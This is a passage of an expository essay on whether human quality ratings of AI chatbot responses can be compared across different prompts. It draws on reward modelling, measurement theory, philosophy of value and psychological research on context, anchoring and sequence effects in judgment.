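# Whether human quality judgments are comparable across different prompts and contexts

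## What does it mean to compare the quality of answers to different prompts?

Developers of AI chatbots rely on human judgments of quality to train and test their models. Some people score single answers, and others pick the better of two. Either way, they usually look at answers to one request at a time. Developers then treat the results as points on a common scale. They average scores over thousands of unrelated requests, keep the highest-scoring answers to a mix of requests as training data, and train a model to earn higher scores whatever a user asks. Each of these steps relies on a different assumption about how judgments of answers to different requests relate.

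A prompt is the request a user gives to an AI model. The prompt and any earlier conversation form the context of the answer. A response is one answer by a model to one prompt, and an annotator is a person who judges responses, usually for pay.

### Three claims about four ratings

Suppose an annotator rates two responses to each of two prompts. One prompt asks for a short birthday rhyme for a sister who is turning forty, and the other asks how much paracetamol an adult may safely take in a day. The annotator gives each response an absolute rating, which is a score for that response alone on a fixed scale, here 0 to 4. A neat rhyme gets a 4, and a clumsy one that omits her age gets a 2. A response with the correct daily limit for paracetamol gets a 3 because it omits the warning about liver disease, and one that spaces the doses properly but gives twice the correct limit gets a 1.

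Someone who reads these four numbers might believe any of three things:

- **Order within a prompt.** The neat rhyme is better than the clumsy one, and the correct dose is better than the wrong one.
- **Level comparability.** A higher score means a better response even when the prompts differ. The neat rhyme, with its 4, is then a better response than the correct dose, with its 3.
- **Difference comparability.** Equal score gaps on different prompts stand for equally large improvements. Both gaps here are 2 points, so replacing the clumsy rhyme with the neat one improves matters exactly as much as replacing the dangerous dose with the correct one.

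The same four numbers seem to support both the order of the answers within each prompt and the claim that the improvements are equal. Hardly anyone would dispute the order, but the claim about equal improvements sounds absurd, at least if a patient is going to act on the answer. The table shows the original ratings beside two altered versions.

| Response | Original rating | Rhymes lowered by 2 | Every rating squared |
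|---|---|---|---|
| Neat rhyme | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Clumsy rhyme | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct dose | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order within each prompt is the same in all three columns. Lowering the rhyme scores puts the correct dose above the neat rhyme but leaves both gaps at 2 points. Squaring the scores keeps the original order of all four responses but changes the gaps to 12 and 8. Difference comparability can therefore hold when level comparability fails, and vice versa. If the annotator can vouch only for the order within each prompt, all three columns record her judgments equally well.

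How much this matters depends on what a developer does with the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that choosing the best response to one prompt requires only the order within that prompt, while filtering a dataset that spans many prompts requires scores that are comparable between them. A prompt offset, a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, does not change which response is chosen, but it can change which responses are filtered out. In the example, a developer who discards the lowest-rated of the four responses removes the dangerously wrong dose under the original ratings, but under the lowered ratings she removes the clumsy rhyme and keeps the wrong dose.

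Two people can agree on which response is better for each prompt and still disagree about which AI model is better. Suppose model A writes the neat rhyme but gives the wrong dose, and model B writes the clumsy rhyme but gives the correct dose. Both people prefer A's rhyme and B's dose, but they prefer different models because one cares more about the rhyme and the other about the dose. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) bases a proof on such a case. A procedure that uses only which response is better on each prompt receives identical data from both people, so it must pick the same model for both, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

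### How judgments become scores

Absolute ratings are the most direct way to collect judgments. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset, about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), its successor from the chip company NVIDIA, used the same scale with about 1,000 annotators, at least three of whom rated each response. Its guidelines define a helpfulness score of 4 as "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" and a score of 0 as missing the essence of what the user wanted.

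That wording ties the score to the prompt. In one worked example in the guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The response "No" gets a 4, and a full sentence saying the same thing gets a 3. In another example, a list of some twenty ways to prevent and treat eczema, which breaks off mid-word, also gets a 3. The ratings make sense as a measure of how completely each response met its own request, but the guidelines give annotators no reason to conclude that the single word is a better piece of work than the list. The ratings are also partly relative, because annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other so that a much better response would get a much higher number.

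In a same-prompt comparison, the annotator chooses between two responses to the same prompt. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both choices and ratings from human annotators, turned the ratings into choices (a 5 beats a 4), and found that the two methods disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of the disagreement comes from ties and noise. They counted a disagreement whenever one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and even on direct choices a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. The disagreements also fell on pairs that annotators saw as close. Still, the order within a prompt, the safest of the three claims, is considerably less reliable for close pairs than the birthday rhymes suggest.

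In a cross-prompt comparison, a rater chooses the better of two responses to different prompts, such as a poem that rhymes neatly and an answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine. Developers seldom ask raters for these comparisons.

Since nobody can judge every possible response, developers train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to give any prompt and response a numerical score. With absolute ratings the training is simple: the model learns to predict the rating. With choices it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking competitors such as sports teams. If responses *i* and *j* have scores *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the chance that an annotator prefers *i* is

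$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If the neat rhyme has a score of 4 and the clumsy one a score of 2, the difference is 2 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so annotators should prefer the neat rhyme about 88 times in 100. Scores of 104 and 102 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. The gap between two scores therefore describes how reliably people choose one response over the other. It does not necessarily describe how much better that response is, since everyone might agree on a trivial improvement.

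Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions needed to derive the Bradley-Terry formula. The first is that every prompt-response pair has a fixed true utility. The second is that each annotator adds a personal bias to that utility and picks the response with the higher total. The third is that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve.

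They also explain how so few comparisons can produce scores. In a public chatbot arena, more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, plenty to estimate one score per model. In reward modeling, by contrast, each response typically appears in a single comparison. The reward model learns how features of the text relate to score, so it can apply what it learns from one pair to responses that no annotator has compared.

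This mathematics does not require the two responses to share a prompt, as Sun and colleagues stress. But it assumes that every pair of prompt and response has a fixed utility, which already places the rhyme and the dose on one scale. The theory gives a way to estimate such a scale if it exists, but is not evidence that it does.

Wang and colleagues instead distinguish reward models by their training data. They write that when a model learned from same-prompt comparisons, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, but that it is better when the model learned from ratings. The claim about comparisons follows from the formula, but the claim about ratings holds only if the annotators' ratings are themselves comparable across prompts. Even a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will reproduce any inconsistency in them.

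### What kind of scale a rating is

Psychologists argued about numbers like these long before people rated chatbots. Stevens wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) after a British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and had failed to agree. He proposed classifying scales by how one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, records only order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also have meaning. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one constant and adding another, which keeps equal intervals equal. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one may only multiply by a constant.

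In these terms, ordering responses within each prompt gives each prompt its own ordinal scale. Level comparability puts all responses on a single ordinal scale. Difference comparability requires a one-point difference to represent the same difference in quality on every prompt, though each prompt can have its own zero. A ratio scale would let us say that the neat rhyme is twice as good as the clumsy one. The 0-to-4 scale hardly supports that, because its 0 marks a useless response, and a response that recommends a dangerous dose is worse than that.

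The distinction matters when comparing models by their average ratings. In the example, model A's ratings are 4 and 1 and model B's are 2 and 3, so both average 2.5. Squaring every rating preserves the order of all four responses but puts model A ahead, 8.5 to 6.5. Lowering only the original rating of the wrong dose, from 1 to 0, also preserves the order but puts model B ahead, 2.5 to 2. So even full level comparability would not settle which model has the better average. Lowering the original ratings of both rhymes by 2 points leaves the models tied, at 1.5, because both answered that prompt. Comparing averages over the same prompts therefore doesn't require a common zero, but it does require that a given gap in ratings mean the same difference in quality everywhere.

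Stevens held that most scales in psychology are ordinal and that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. He still granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, but warned that such means are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates his rule in general form, saying that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate set of numbers is exchanged for another, as when inches are converted to centimetres.

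Statisticians have disputed the rule since it appeared. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply it today ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. One can agree with them about which statistics an analyst may compute and still worry about comparing models A and B by their averages. If relabelling can make either model win while preserving every ordering judgment, the result depends on the spacing of the labels, and someone has to justify that spacing.

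### Why two scores may fail to compare

If the 4 for the neat rhyme and the 3 for the correct dose are not comparable, there are at least three different possible explanations.

The most mundane explanation is that the annotator uses the scale differently on the two prompts. She may be generous with poetry and strict with medical answers, or she may have just read several bad poems, since surrounding items can affect a rating. In this case, the comparison has a true answer, but the ratings don't reflect it accurately. With enough information about how she rates, someone could correct for the difference.

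Another possibility is that "quality" means wit and metre when judging a rhyme, but accuracy and safety when judging an answer about a medicine's dose. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) insists that every comparison of value needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. The claim that Mozart is better than Michelangelo is incomplete without one, because he might be better at composing or at chess. Comparing the rhyme with the dose answer also requires a covering consideration. The neat rhyme is better at doing completely what the user requested, since the dose answer omitted a warning, but the dose answer probably does the user more good. An annotator who gets no instruction may use one standard on Monday and the other on Tuesday, so the instructions should specify which is meant. It is always possible to name a covering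 consideration, because Chang allows it to be just a list of everything relevant, such as "goodness as a career".

Even with the question fixed and the annotator perfectly consistent, there may be no fact about which response is better. The main argument for this is the small-improvement argument. Chang illustrates it with a career in law and a career in philosophy, neither of which seems better than the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it still does not seem better than the philosophical one. Had the two careers been equally good, the raise would have made the legal career the better one. This follows from a principle that Andersson and Herlitz state in the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*: whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The careers are therefore not equally good, even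 though neither is better.

The same argument applies to the example. Suppose that, overall, the neat rhyme is neither better nor worse than the medical answer with the correct dose. Replacing one word in the rhyme with a slightly better one would improve it, but few people would say this made it better than the medical answer.

Chang uses a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the objection that one of the two items really is better and we cannot tell which. A drinker can find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. She does not seem to be missing any fact about her own taste. Chang thinks such items are still comparable, by a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

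The more serious reply is that these cases show only vagueness. John Broome defends it in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*. Some colours are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not redder, because "redder" is vague, and Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. A vague word can be treated as having many sharp meanings, with a statement definitely true only if it is true on all of them. The dose ranks above the rhyme on a sharp meaning of "quality" that gives great weight to safety, but below it on one that gives more weight to charm. The improved rhyme ranks above the original on every sharp meaning, but above the dose on only some. This reproduces everything the small-improvement argument describes, even though the ranking is complete on each sharp meaning. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a related objection, that the argument cannot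 distinguish incomparability from this sort of indeterminacy.

Broome once had an argument closer to a proof, which rested on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample to the principle and argues only that vagueness gives the better account. Chang replies in the same collection that people can settle vagueness by stipulation. She argues that stipulating that a man with thinning hair counts as bald settles the matter, but stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design still leaves open which is better.

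The dispute is unresolved, but both views raise problems for using a single score. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so scores cannot represent two responses as on a par. If Broome is right, using a score means tacitly choosing one sharp meaning of "quality" out of many. The Bradley-Terry formula is just as strict, because it implies that if annotators split evenly between the rhyme and the dose, even the slightest improvement to the rhyme must push its share above half.

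Some answers to different prompts are easy to compare. Chang notes that a superb example of one kind usually beats a pitiful example of another, even when the kinds are very different. Few people would hesitate to rank a neat rhyme above an answer recommending a dose that could put someone in hospital. The comparison is hard when both responses are decent and each is good in its own way.

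## How do the surrounding items change a rating?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with simple things such as weights, tones and lemonade, because they can control what a person lifts, hears or tastes before each rating. In a typical experiment, someone lifts a series of weights and rates each one from 1 (very light) to 7 (very heavy). When the experimenter replaces some of the weights and repeats the procedure, people rate the unchanged weights differently.

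### Position in the range and rank

Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, explains these shifts by two properties of the set. One is how far up the range from the lowest item to the highest the item lies, and the other is what share of the items it beats. His range-frequency theory treats a judgment as a weighted mean of the two:

$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the item's position in the range, *F*ᵢ is its rank, and the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. A summary of *theories of contextual judgement* puts *w* at about 0.5 and spells out the two parts:

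$$R_i = \frac{s_i - s_{min}}{s_{max} - s_{min}} \qquad F_i = \frac{r_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

The item's true value is *s*ᵢ, its rank counted from the bottom is *r*ᵢ, and *N* is the number of items. The result, *J*, runs from 0 to 1, so the rating on a scale of 1 to 5 is 1 + 4*J*.

Suppose a response has a true quality of 60 out of 100, and an annotator rates it in a batch with three others of quality 20, 30 and 70. It is 40 points above the worst response, and the range is 50 points, so *R* is 0.8. It ranks third from the bottom of four, so *F* is 2/3. With equal weights, *J* is 0.73 and the rating is about 3.9. Now suppose the other three have qualities of 50, 90 and 100. The same response is 10 points above the worst and ranks second from the bottom, so *R* is 0.2, *F* is 1/3, and the rating falls to about 2.1.

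| Place in the batch | Quality in the weaker batch | Quality in the stronger batch | Predicted rating in either batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 2.1 |
| Third | 60 | 90 | 3.9 |
| Highest | 70 | 100 | 5.0 |

Every response in the stronger batch is 30 points better than its counterpart in the weaker one, but the predicted ratings are identical. If the two batches answered different prompts, the ratings would preserve the order within each prompt but hide the 30-point difference between prompts. Level comparability would fail, because a response of quality 70 in the weaker batch would get a 5, while one of quality 90 in the stronger batch would get a 3.9.

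Rating differences are comparable across the two batches in this example only because the batches have the same spacing. In the weaker batch, improving a response from quality 30 to 60 raises its rating by 1.9 points. If the best response in that batch had a quality of 100 instead of 70, the same improvement would raise the rating by 1.4 points. If the best response stayed at 70 but the annotator had also seen responses of quality 40 and 50, the improvement would raise the rating by 2.4 points.

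Parducci tested the theory with money, which has an obvious true value. Participants turned over cards, won the amount shown and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group could win between 1 and 21 cents and mostly won the larger amounts in that range. The other could win between 7 and 27 cents and mostly won the smaller amounts in that range. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second group's was 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5.

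The formula predicts this closely. Averaged over all the items, it becomes

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{s} - \text{midpoint}}{\text{range}}$$

For the first group, the mean of 14 cents is 3 above the midpoint of 11, and the range is 20. With equal weights, the average judgment is 0.575, or about 4.5 on the 7-point scale. For the second group, 14 is 3 below the midpoint, which gives about 3.5.

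Harry Helson's older adaptation-level theory holds that people judge each thing against the average of what they have experienced. Because the two groups had equal averages, the theory does not explain why one was a full point happier than the other. Researchers still argue about how much rank contributes. The paper on *contextual effects in salary satisfaction* describes a recent exchange in which Wort and colleagues objected that a 2021 study had not ruled out effects of rank and had ignored a large body of evidence for them.

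These shifts are large. Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments on qualities such as the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces. In each, people rated the same middling item in two contexts, and the ratings differed by 11% to 42% of the scale, or 0.4 to 1.7 points on a scale of 1 to 5. The experimenters chose lopsided sets to produce such differences, so an ordinary batch of responses would probably produce smaller ones.

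A different context may change how people see an item, or only how they use the rating labels. If only the labels move, an annotator who saw both batches side by side could still pick the better response. Parducci thinks ratings and choices can differ in this way. People may prefer every outcome in one set to every outcome in another and still report less satisfaction, on average, with the set they prefer. But context may also change perception. In the experiments reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, people judged how similar colours were without naming any category. Some saw equal numbers of colours from two categories, while others saw 90% from one. The two groups perceived the similarities between colours differently. This doesn't show what happens when people judge the quality of text, but it makes it less safe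 to assume that their underlying judgments stay the same when their labels shift.

### Can people keep a fixed scale in memory?

An annotator could avoid these effects if she remembered exactly what a 3 looks like and compared every response with that memory. Absolute identification experiments test this ability in about its simplest form. A listener learns, say, ten tones that differ only in pitch, numbered from lowest to highest. She then hears one tone at a time, has to give its number, and is usually told the right answer after each attempt.

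People are bad at identifying things presented one at a time, a problem the psychologist George Miller drew attention to in 1956. Listeners who can easily tell two neighbouring tones apart have trouble naming a tone heard alone. They hardly ever make mistakes when the tone comes from a set of two or three, but they make frequent mistakes when the set has five or more.

Researchers express the limit in bits. Naming four equally likely items perfectly transmits two bits, and naming eight transmits three. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, collect the limits from earlier experiments. The best result for pitch is 2.3 bits, equivalent to naming about five tones without error. For sweetness and saltiness it is 1.7 bits, or about three levels, and for the strength of a smell it is 1.5. People do better with some visual properties, reaching up to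 3.5 bits for hue and 4.5 for the angle of a line. Once people can tell neighbouring items apart, spacing them more widely helps very little.

A five-point rating scale also requires 2.3 bits if raters use every point equally often, so the best listeners could just about use such a scale consistently for pitch. The comparison with text is loose. Responses differ in many ways at once, which gives a reader more information than a single tone does, but quality is much harder to perceive than pitch, and annotators seldom learn a correct answer.

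Stewart and colleagues explain the limit by proposing that people compare each tone with the previous one, not with a stored scale. In their relative judgment model, a listener estimates the difference between the two tones, converts it into steps and adds it to the previous tone's number. If the last tone was a 4 and this one sounds three steps higher, she answers 7. The conversion is noisy, especially when many answers remain possible.

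The model also assumes that traces of earlier differences get mixed into the current one. If the listener judges the size of a step correctly and knows the last answer, then apart from the noise her response is

$$\text{response}_n = S_n + \alpha_1(S_{n-1} - S_{n-2}) + \alpha_2(S_{n-2} - S_{n-3}) + \dots$$

where *S*ₙ is the correct number for the current tone, *S*ₙ₋₁ the number for the one before, and so on. The weights α are positive and get smaller for older differences. The previous tone therefore pulls the response towards itself. The tone before that enters twice, with weight α₂ − α₁, which is negative, so it pushes the response away. For one of their experiments the best-fitting α₁ was about 0.11. After a 2 and then a 9, the first of these terms would raise the next answer by almost 0.8 of a step.

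That experiment had 120 students name tones from sets of six, eight or ten, with neighbouring tones 6% or 12% apart in frequency. Their answers carried between 1.26 and 1.52 bits of information, enough to tell fewer than three tones apart, however many were in the set. The answers leaned towards the previous tone and away from tones further back, as the formula implies. But the students got the direction of the pitch change wrong in only 1.2% of responses. When one of ten tones came twice in a row, they named it correctly more than 98% of the time.

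In a second experiment, Stewart and colleagues gave 19 students false feedback on 5% of trials, always misstating the correct answer by one step. If people add a difference to the last number, the error should carry over into the next answer. It did, by 0.57 of a step on average, though the model predicts a full step. The next answer also shifted when the false feedback happened to confirm a student's mistake. This is evidence against the explanation that students have a stored scale and renumber it when told they were wrong, since in those cases they had no reason to renumber.

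An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater is closer to what an annotator does when moving between unlike prompts. Listeners identified which of eight loudness levels they heard, and each sound was randomly either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type changed, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy fell. It should have risen if that influence were only a bias. This suggests that people were relying on the comparison with the previous sound and found the comparison harder to make across types. An annotator who goes from a poem to a medical answer may likewise lose a useful point of reference along with a source of bias.

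The strongest version of the relative judgment model is that people keep no lasting record of absolute magnitudes. Stewart and colleagues concede that this "may well be too strong". When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds overnight, listeners' answers were biased towards the previous day's numbering, so they must have remembered something for at least a day. Stewart and colleagues still make the narrower claim that people do the task by relative judgment, whether their absolute memories are poor or just unused.

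Other psychologists think people rely mainly on those memories. In exemplar models, people store each item with its label and compare new items with the whole collection. In the SAMBA model, they remember the two ends of the range and place the new item between them. In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent challenge the relative account by asking people to make relative judgments explicitly. Sixteen students saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes each line was from the one before. They were right only 35% of the time even when the line had not changed, and for large jumps they did no better than chance (12.5%). People therefore seem unlikely to identify lines by judging each one relative to the last.

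Guest and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. Students learned the correct size of each jump but not which line they had seen, so they lacked the information that people build on in the relative judgment model. People might also make such comparisons automatically without being able to report them.

The two sides have moved closer. SAMBA can reproduce the effect of false feedback, but to match people's accuracy on repeated items, its developers had to assume that the previous item replaced one end of the remembered range on 62.5% of trials. On the other side, Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accept that people need some long-term knowledge when items are unevenly spaced, and deny only that this knowledge links magnitudes directly to labels.

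Ratings of text may not be comparable across prompts, whether an annotator judges each response against the last one or against the worst and best she remembers. If she uses the last response, her scale drifts constantly. If she uses the remembered worst and best, her scale is steadier, but her ratings are comparable across prompts only if she uses the same worst and best for poems as for medical answers.

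### Anchoring, contrast and assimilation

People often call all these effects "anchoring", but they can move a rating in opposite directions. In the narrow sense, anchoring is a pull towards a number someone has supplied. Contrast moves a rating away from other items, so that a mediocre rhyme is rated higher after a terrible one, while assimilation moves it towards them, so that the same rhyme is rated lower. Because contrast and assimilation can partly cancel, a small average effect may be the sum of two larger ones with opposite signs.

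Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested for anchoring in ratings of early chatbots' replies. Their 77 online workers each rated 50 sets of replies to Reddit conversations for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half of the workers also saw a standard reply to each conversation, labelled with a value of 100. When both questions were on one screen, the mean rating was 72.94 with the standard reply and 58.92 without it. When the questions were on separate screens, the means were 69.02 and 61.25.

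The workers who saw the standard reply generally agreed more with one another. For readability on the shared screen, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may only show that everyone was relying on the same number, although developers often take agreement as a sign of good ratings. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the reply, because workers always saw them together. A good example reply might help people rate more accurately even without a number.

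The labelling also makes ratings harder to compare across prompts. Every standard reply got a value of 100, whether it was brilliant or adequate. A worker who rates other replies relative to the standard reply will therefore rate them more harshly when it is brilliant than when it is adequate. This would create a prompt offset unrelated to the quality of the replies being rated.

### Sequence effects in annotation

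One rating can affect the next even without an anchor. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects in existing datasets. They predicted each worker's judgments from the worker's previous judgment and a reference judgment of the current item, which came from experts or from the average of many workers. If people judged each item on its own merits, including the previous judgment would not improve the prediction.

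Workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next in two tasks with yes-or-no labels. In one task they decided whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other they decided which of two events came first. Among reasonably accurate workers in the second task, the coefficient on the previous label was −0.57, so the odds of giving a particular answer were about 43% lower if the worker had just given it than if she had just given the other one. Contrast could cause this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "yes" several times feels that a "no" is due.

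Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation captured the meaning of a reference text. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations among good workers and by 0.19 among workers whose ratings failed a quality check. For the good workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale.

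Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one, a gap they consider large enough to change how translation systems rank. But a coefficient of 0.03 would produce a gap well under 0.1, so some of the 0.18 may come from less careful workers or from chance differences in the translations themselves.

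One study found no reliable effect of one rating on the next among good workers who rated news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy. These workers gave several other ratings between consecutive anger ratings, which may have weakened any influence. The dataset was also small.

Early ratings also tend to be less extreme than later ones. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores the later they appeared, and the best item got somewhat higher scores. Workers seem to avoid the extremes of the scale until they have seen what else is in the batch. Ratings at the start of a batch therefore understate the differences between items, so a gap between two early scores is hard to compare with a gap between two late ones.

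Newer studies report similar effects in less detail. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) found that annotators' judgments changed with the order in which they saw items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator described a contrast effect: after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed to deserve lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but the paper suggests that such effects may explain part of the disagreement between annotators, who each saw the texts in a different random order.

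### Which effects does a random order remove?

Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order. A response then follows a good one for some workers and a bad one for others, so the previous item's influence becomes noise that shrinks as more people rate the response. A single random order for everyone does not have this benefit. In the translation data, all workers on a batch saw the same order, and averaging the ratings of 15 workers only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12.

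Developers who only want to compare two systems can let all annotators see the items in the same random order, because over enough items each system's outputs will follow good and bad ones about equally often. Individual scores stay biased, however, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using them to train automatic metrics. Reward models also learn from individual scores. With a separate order for each annotator and only about three annotators per response, as in HelpSteer2, much noise would remain, but a reward model can average some of it out over many similar responses.

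Raters' cautious use of the scale at the start of a batch also spreads evenly over the items if enough people rate them in different orders. Reordering doesn't remove the effect of an anchor, because the anchor affects the whole batch. Comparisons within the batch would still hold if the anchor shifted the ratings of every item equally. But on the shared screen in Santhanam and colleagues' experiment, it raised readability ratings by 18 points and coherence ratings by only 10, so the shift was not uniform.

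Range and rank effects depend on which items are in the batch, and Parducci's formula gives the same ratings whatever their order. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) describes an example from image research. Researchers building the LIVE dataset collected ratings of distorted pictures in seven sessions, each devoted to one type of distortion, such as blur or noise. This made the task easier for the raters, but each session had its own scale. To put the scores on a common scale, the researchers had to have people rate some of the pictures again in eight further experiments.

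Mixing prompts within each session would have avoided much of this. If all annotators see a large random sample of responses to all prompts, every response is rated in roughly the same context. Under range-frequency theory, a better response then always gets a higher rating, whichever prompt it answers, so level comparability holds. Difference comparability still fails, because the same improvement raises a rating more where many responses are close in quality.

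Annotators usually see the AI responses to one prompt together, as with the pairs in HelpSteer2. If they judged each pair with no other context, the theory predicts that they would give the better response the top rating and the worse one the bottom rating on every prompt, even if both were excellent or both were useless. Real annotators remember other prompts and have written guidelines, so the effect must be weaker. But shuffling the prompts or swapping the order within a pair doesn't remove it, because each response still has the same partner.

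## Do people judge each thing against its own kind?

The effects of range, rank and order all depend on what else an annotator sees. But an annotator who rates a single birthday rhyme, with nothing before or after it, still has to compare it with something, probably other birthday rhymes. Her rating then reflects how good it is for a birthday rhyme, just as her rating of a medical answer reflects how good it is for a medical answer. If she gives a good example of each a 4, a developer can't tell from those ratings which response is better overall. Shuffling the batch may not help, because the comparisons come from her memory.

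### Comparisons from memory

Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed in *Norm Theory* that people often judge a thing by a standard they put together only after seeing it. The thing brings to mind similar things, remembered or imagined, and people judge it against that set, which Kahneman and Miller call a norm. In their words, "each event brings its own frame of reference into being". People do this so quickly that they easily understand a sentence about a large fly climbing the trunk of a small elephant, although it requires two standards of size at almost the same moment.

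When people judge something, what they compare it with depends on which of its features they hold fixed. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people hold fixed the central features, which define what the thing is, and let the rest vary. As a result, a thing's most important features lose influence when people judge it alone, because everything they compare it with shares those features. Suppose a junior civil servant seems as successful as a senior one in a direct comparison, because better performance reviews make up for the lower rank. When people judge each of them separately, the junior one should seem more successful, since people tend to compare officials with others of the same rank.

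In an experiment by Paul Slovic, which Kahneman and Miller describe, one group rated the attractiveness of a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. Their average rating was 9.4 on a 20-point scale. Another group rated the same bet with an added 29 in 36 chance of losing 5 cents, and their average was 14.4. The second bet is strictly worse, but it looks very good among bets that can lose, because it risks only 5 cents to win $9. The first bet is compared with others that cannot lose, and a small chance of $9 is mediocre among those.

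For AI responses, the natural comparison is with other responses to the same request. Suppose the first letters of a rhyme's lines spell the sister's name. If the user had asked for that, an annotator would probably compare the rhyme with others written under the same constraint, and might rate it higher than if the user had asked only for a rhyme.

Kahneman and Miller expect these effects mainly when people judge a single item. When people rated bets with and without a loss in one series, they tended to rate the bets without a loss higher. In another experiment they cite, people who had been judging weights of several colours by a common standard were then told to judge each weight only against others of its colour, and they largely failed to do so. Annotators who work through hundreds of mixed prompts may therefore develop something closer to a common standard.

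### The same word with different standards

Monica Biernat, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, points out that Michelle Obama, at 5 feet 11 inches, is very tall for a woman, while Barack Obama, at 6 feet 1 inch, is tall for a man. On a scale from "short" to "tall", she might well get the higher rating, but anyone estimating their heights in feet and inches would give him the larger number.

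Biernat calls judging each thing against its own kind a shifting standard. *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments* (Biernat and Manis, 1994) reports four studies of this, using stereotypes such as the beliefs that men are more competent than women and that women are more verbally able than men. Subjective scales encourage people to use a different standard for each group, so their ratings can fail to reveal a stereotype they hold. Scales with a common unit reduce this problem. Biernat describes similar results for income, where people rated certain women as more "financially successful" than certain men but estimated that the women earned less.

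The height and income results show that raters perceived a difference between the groups but expressed it in only one kind of answer. An annotator may similarly have a view about whether the rhyme or the medical answer is better, even if her ratings don't reflect it.

A common unit doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In another of Biernat's examples, people rated a female applicant for a chief-of-staff job as more "competent" than an identical male applicant, yet credited her with less skill on a more objective measure. Since the applicants were identical, the lower rating reflected people's beliefs about women rather than her actual skill. Text quality also has no agreed unit comparable to feet and inches. Biernat accepts that shifting standards are sometimes legitimate, as when a teacher marks second-graders and college students differently.

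### Injuries and frauds

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) tested whether judgments change when people have to compare things of different kinds. They mainly studied punitive damages, which a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim.

The participants were 1,035 people in Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Each received a pair of short cases against large companies, one about a physical injury and the other about a financial loss. In one pair, a child was hospitalized after a childproof safety cap failed, and another company sold repainted cars as new. In the second, a surgeon who ignored safety rules hurt a patient, and a broken contract harmed a supplier. In the third, defective steering injured a driver, and a trustee harmed people by manipulating a trust. In every case, the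 court had already awarded $500,000 in compensation.

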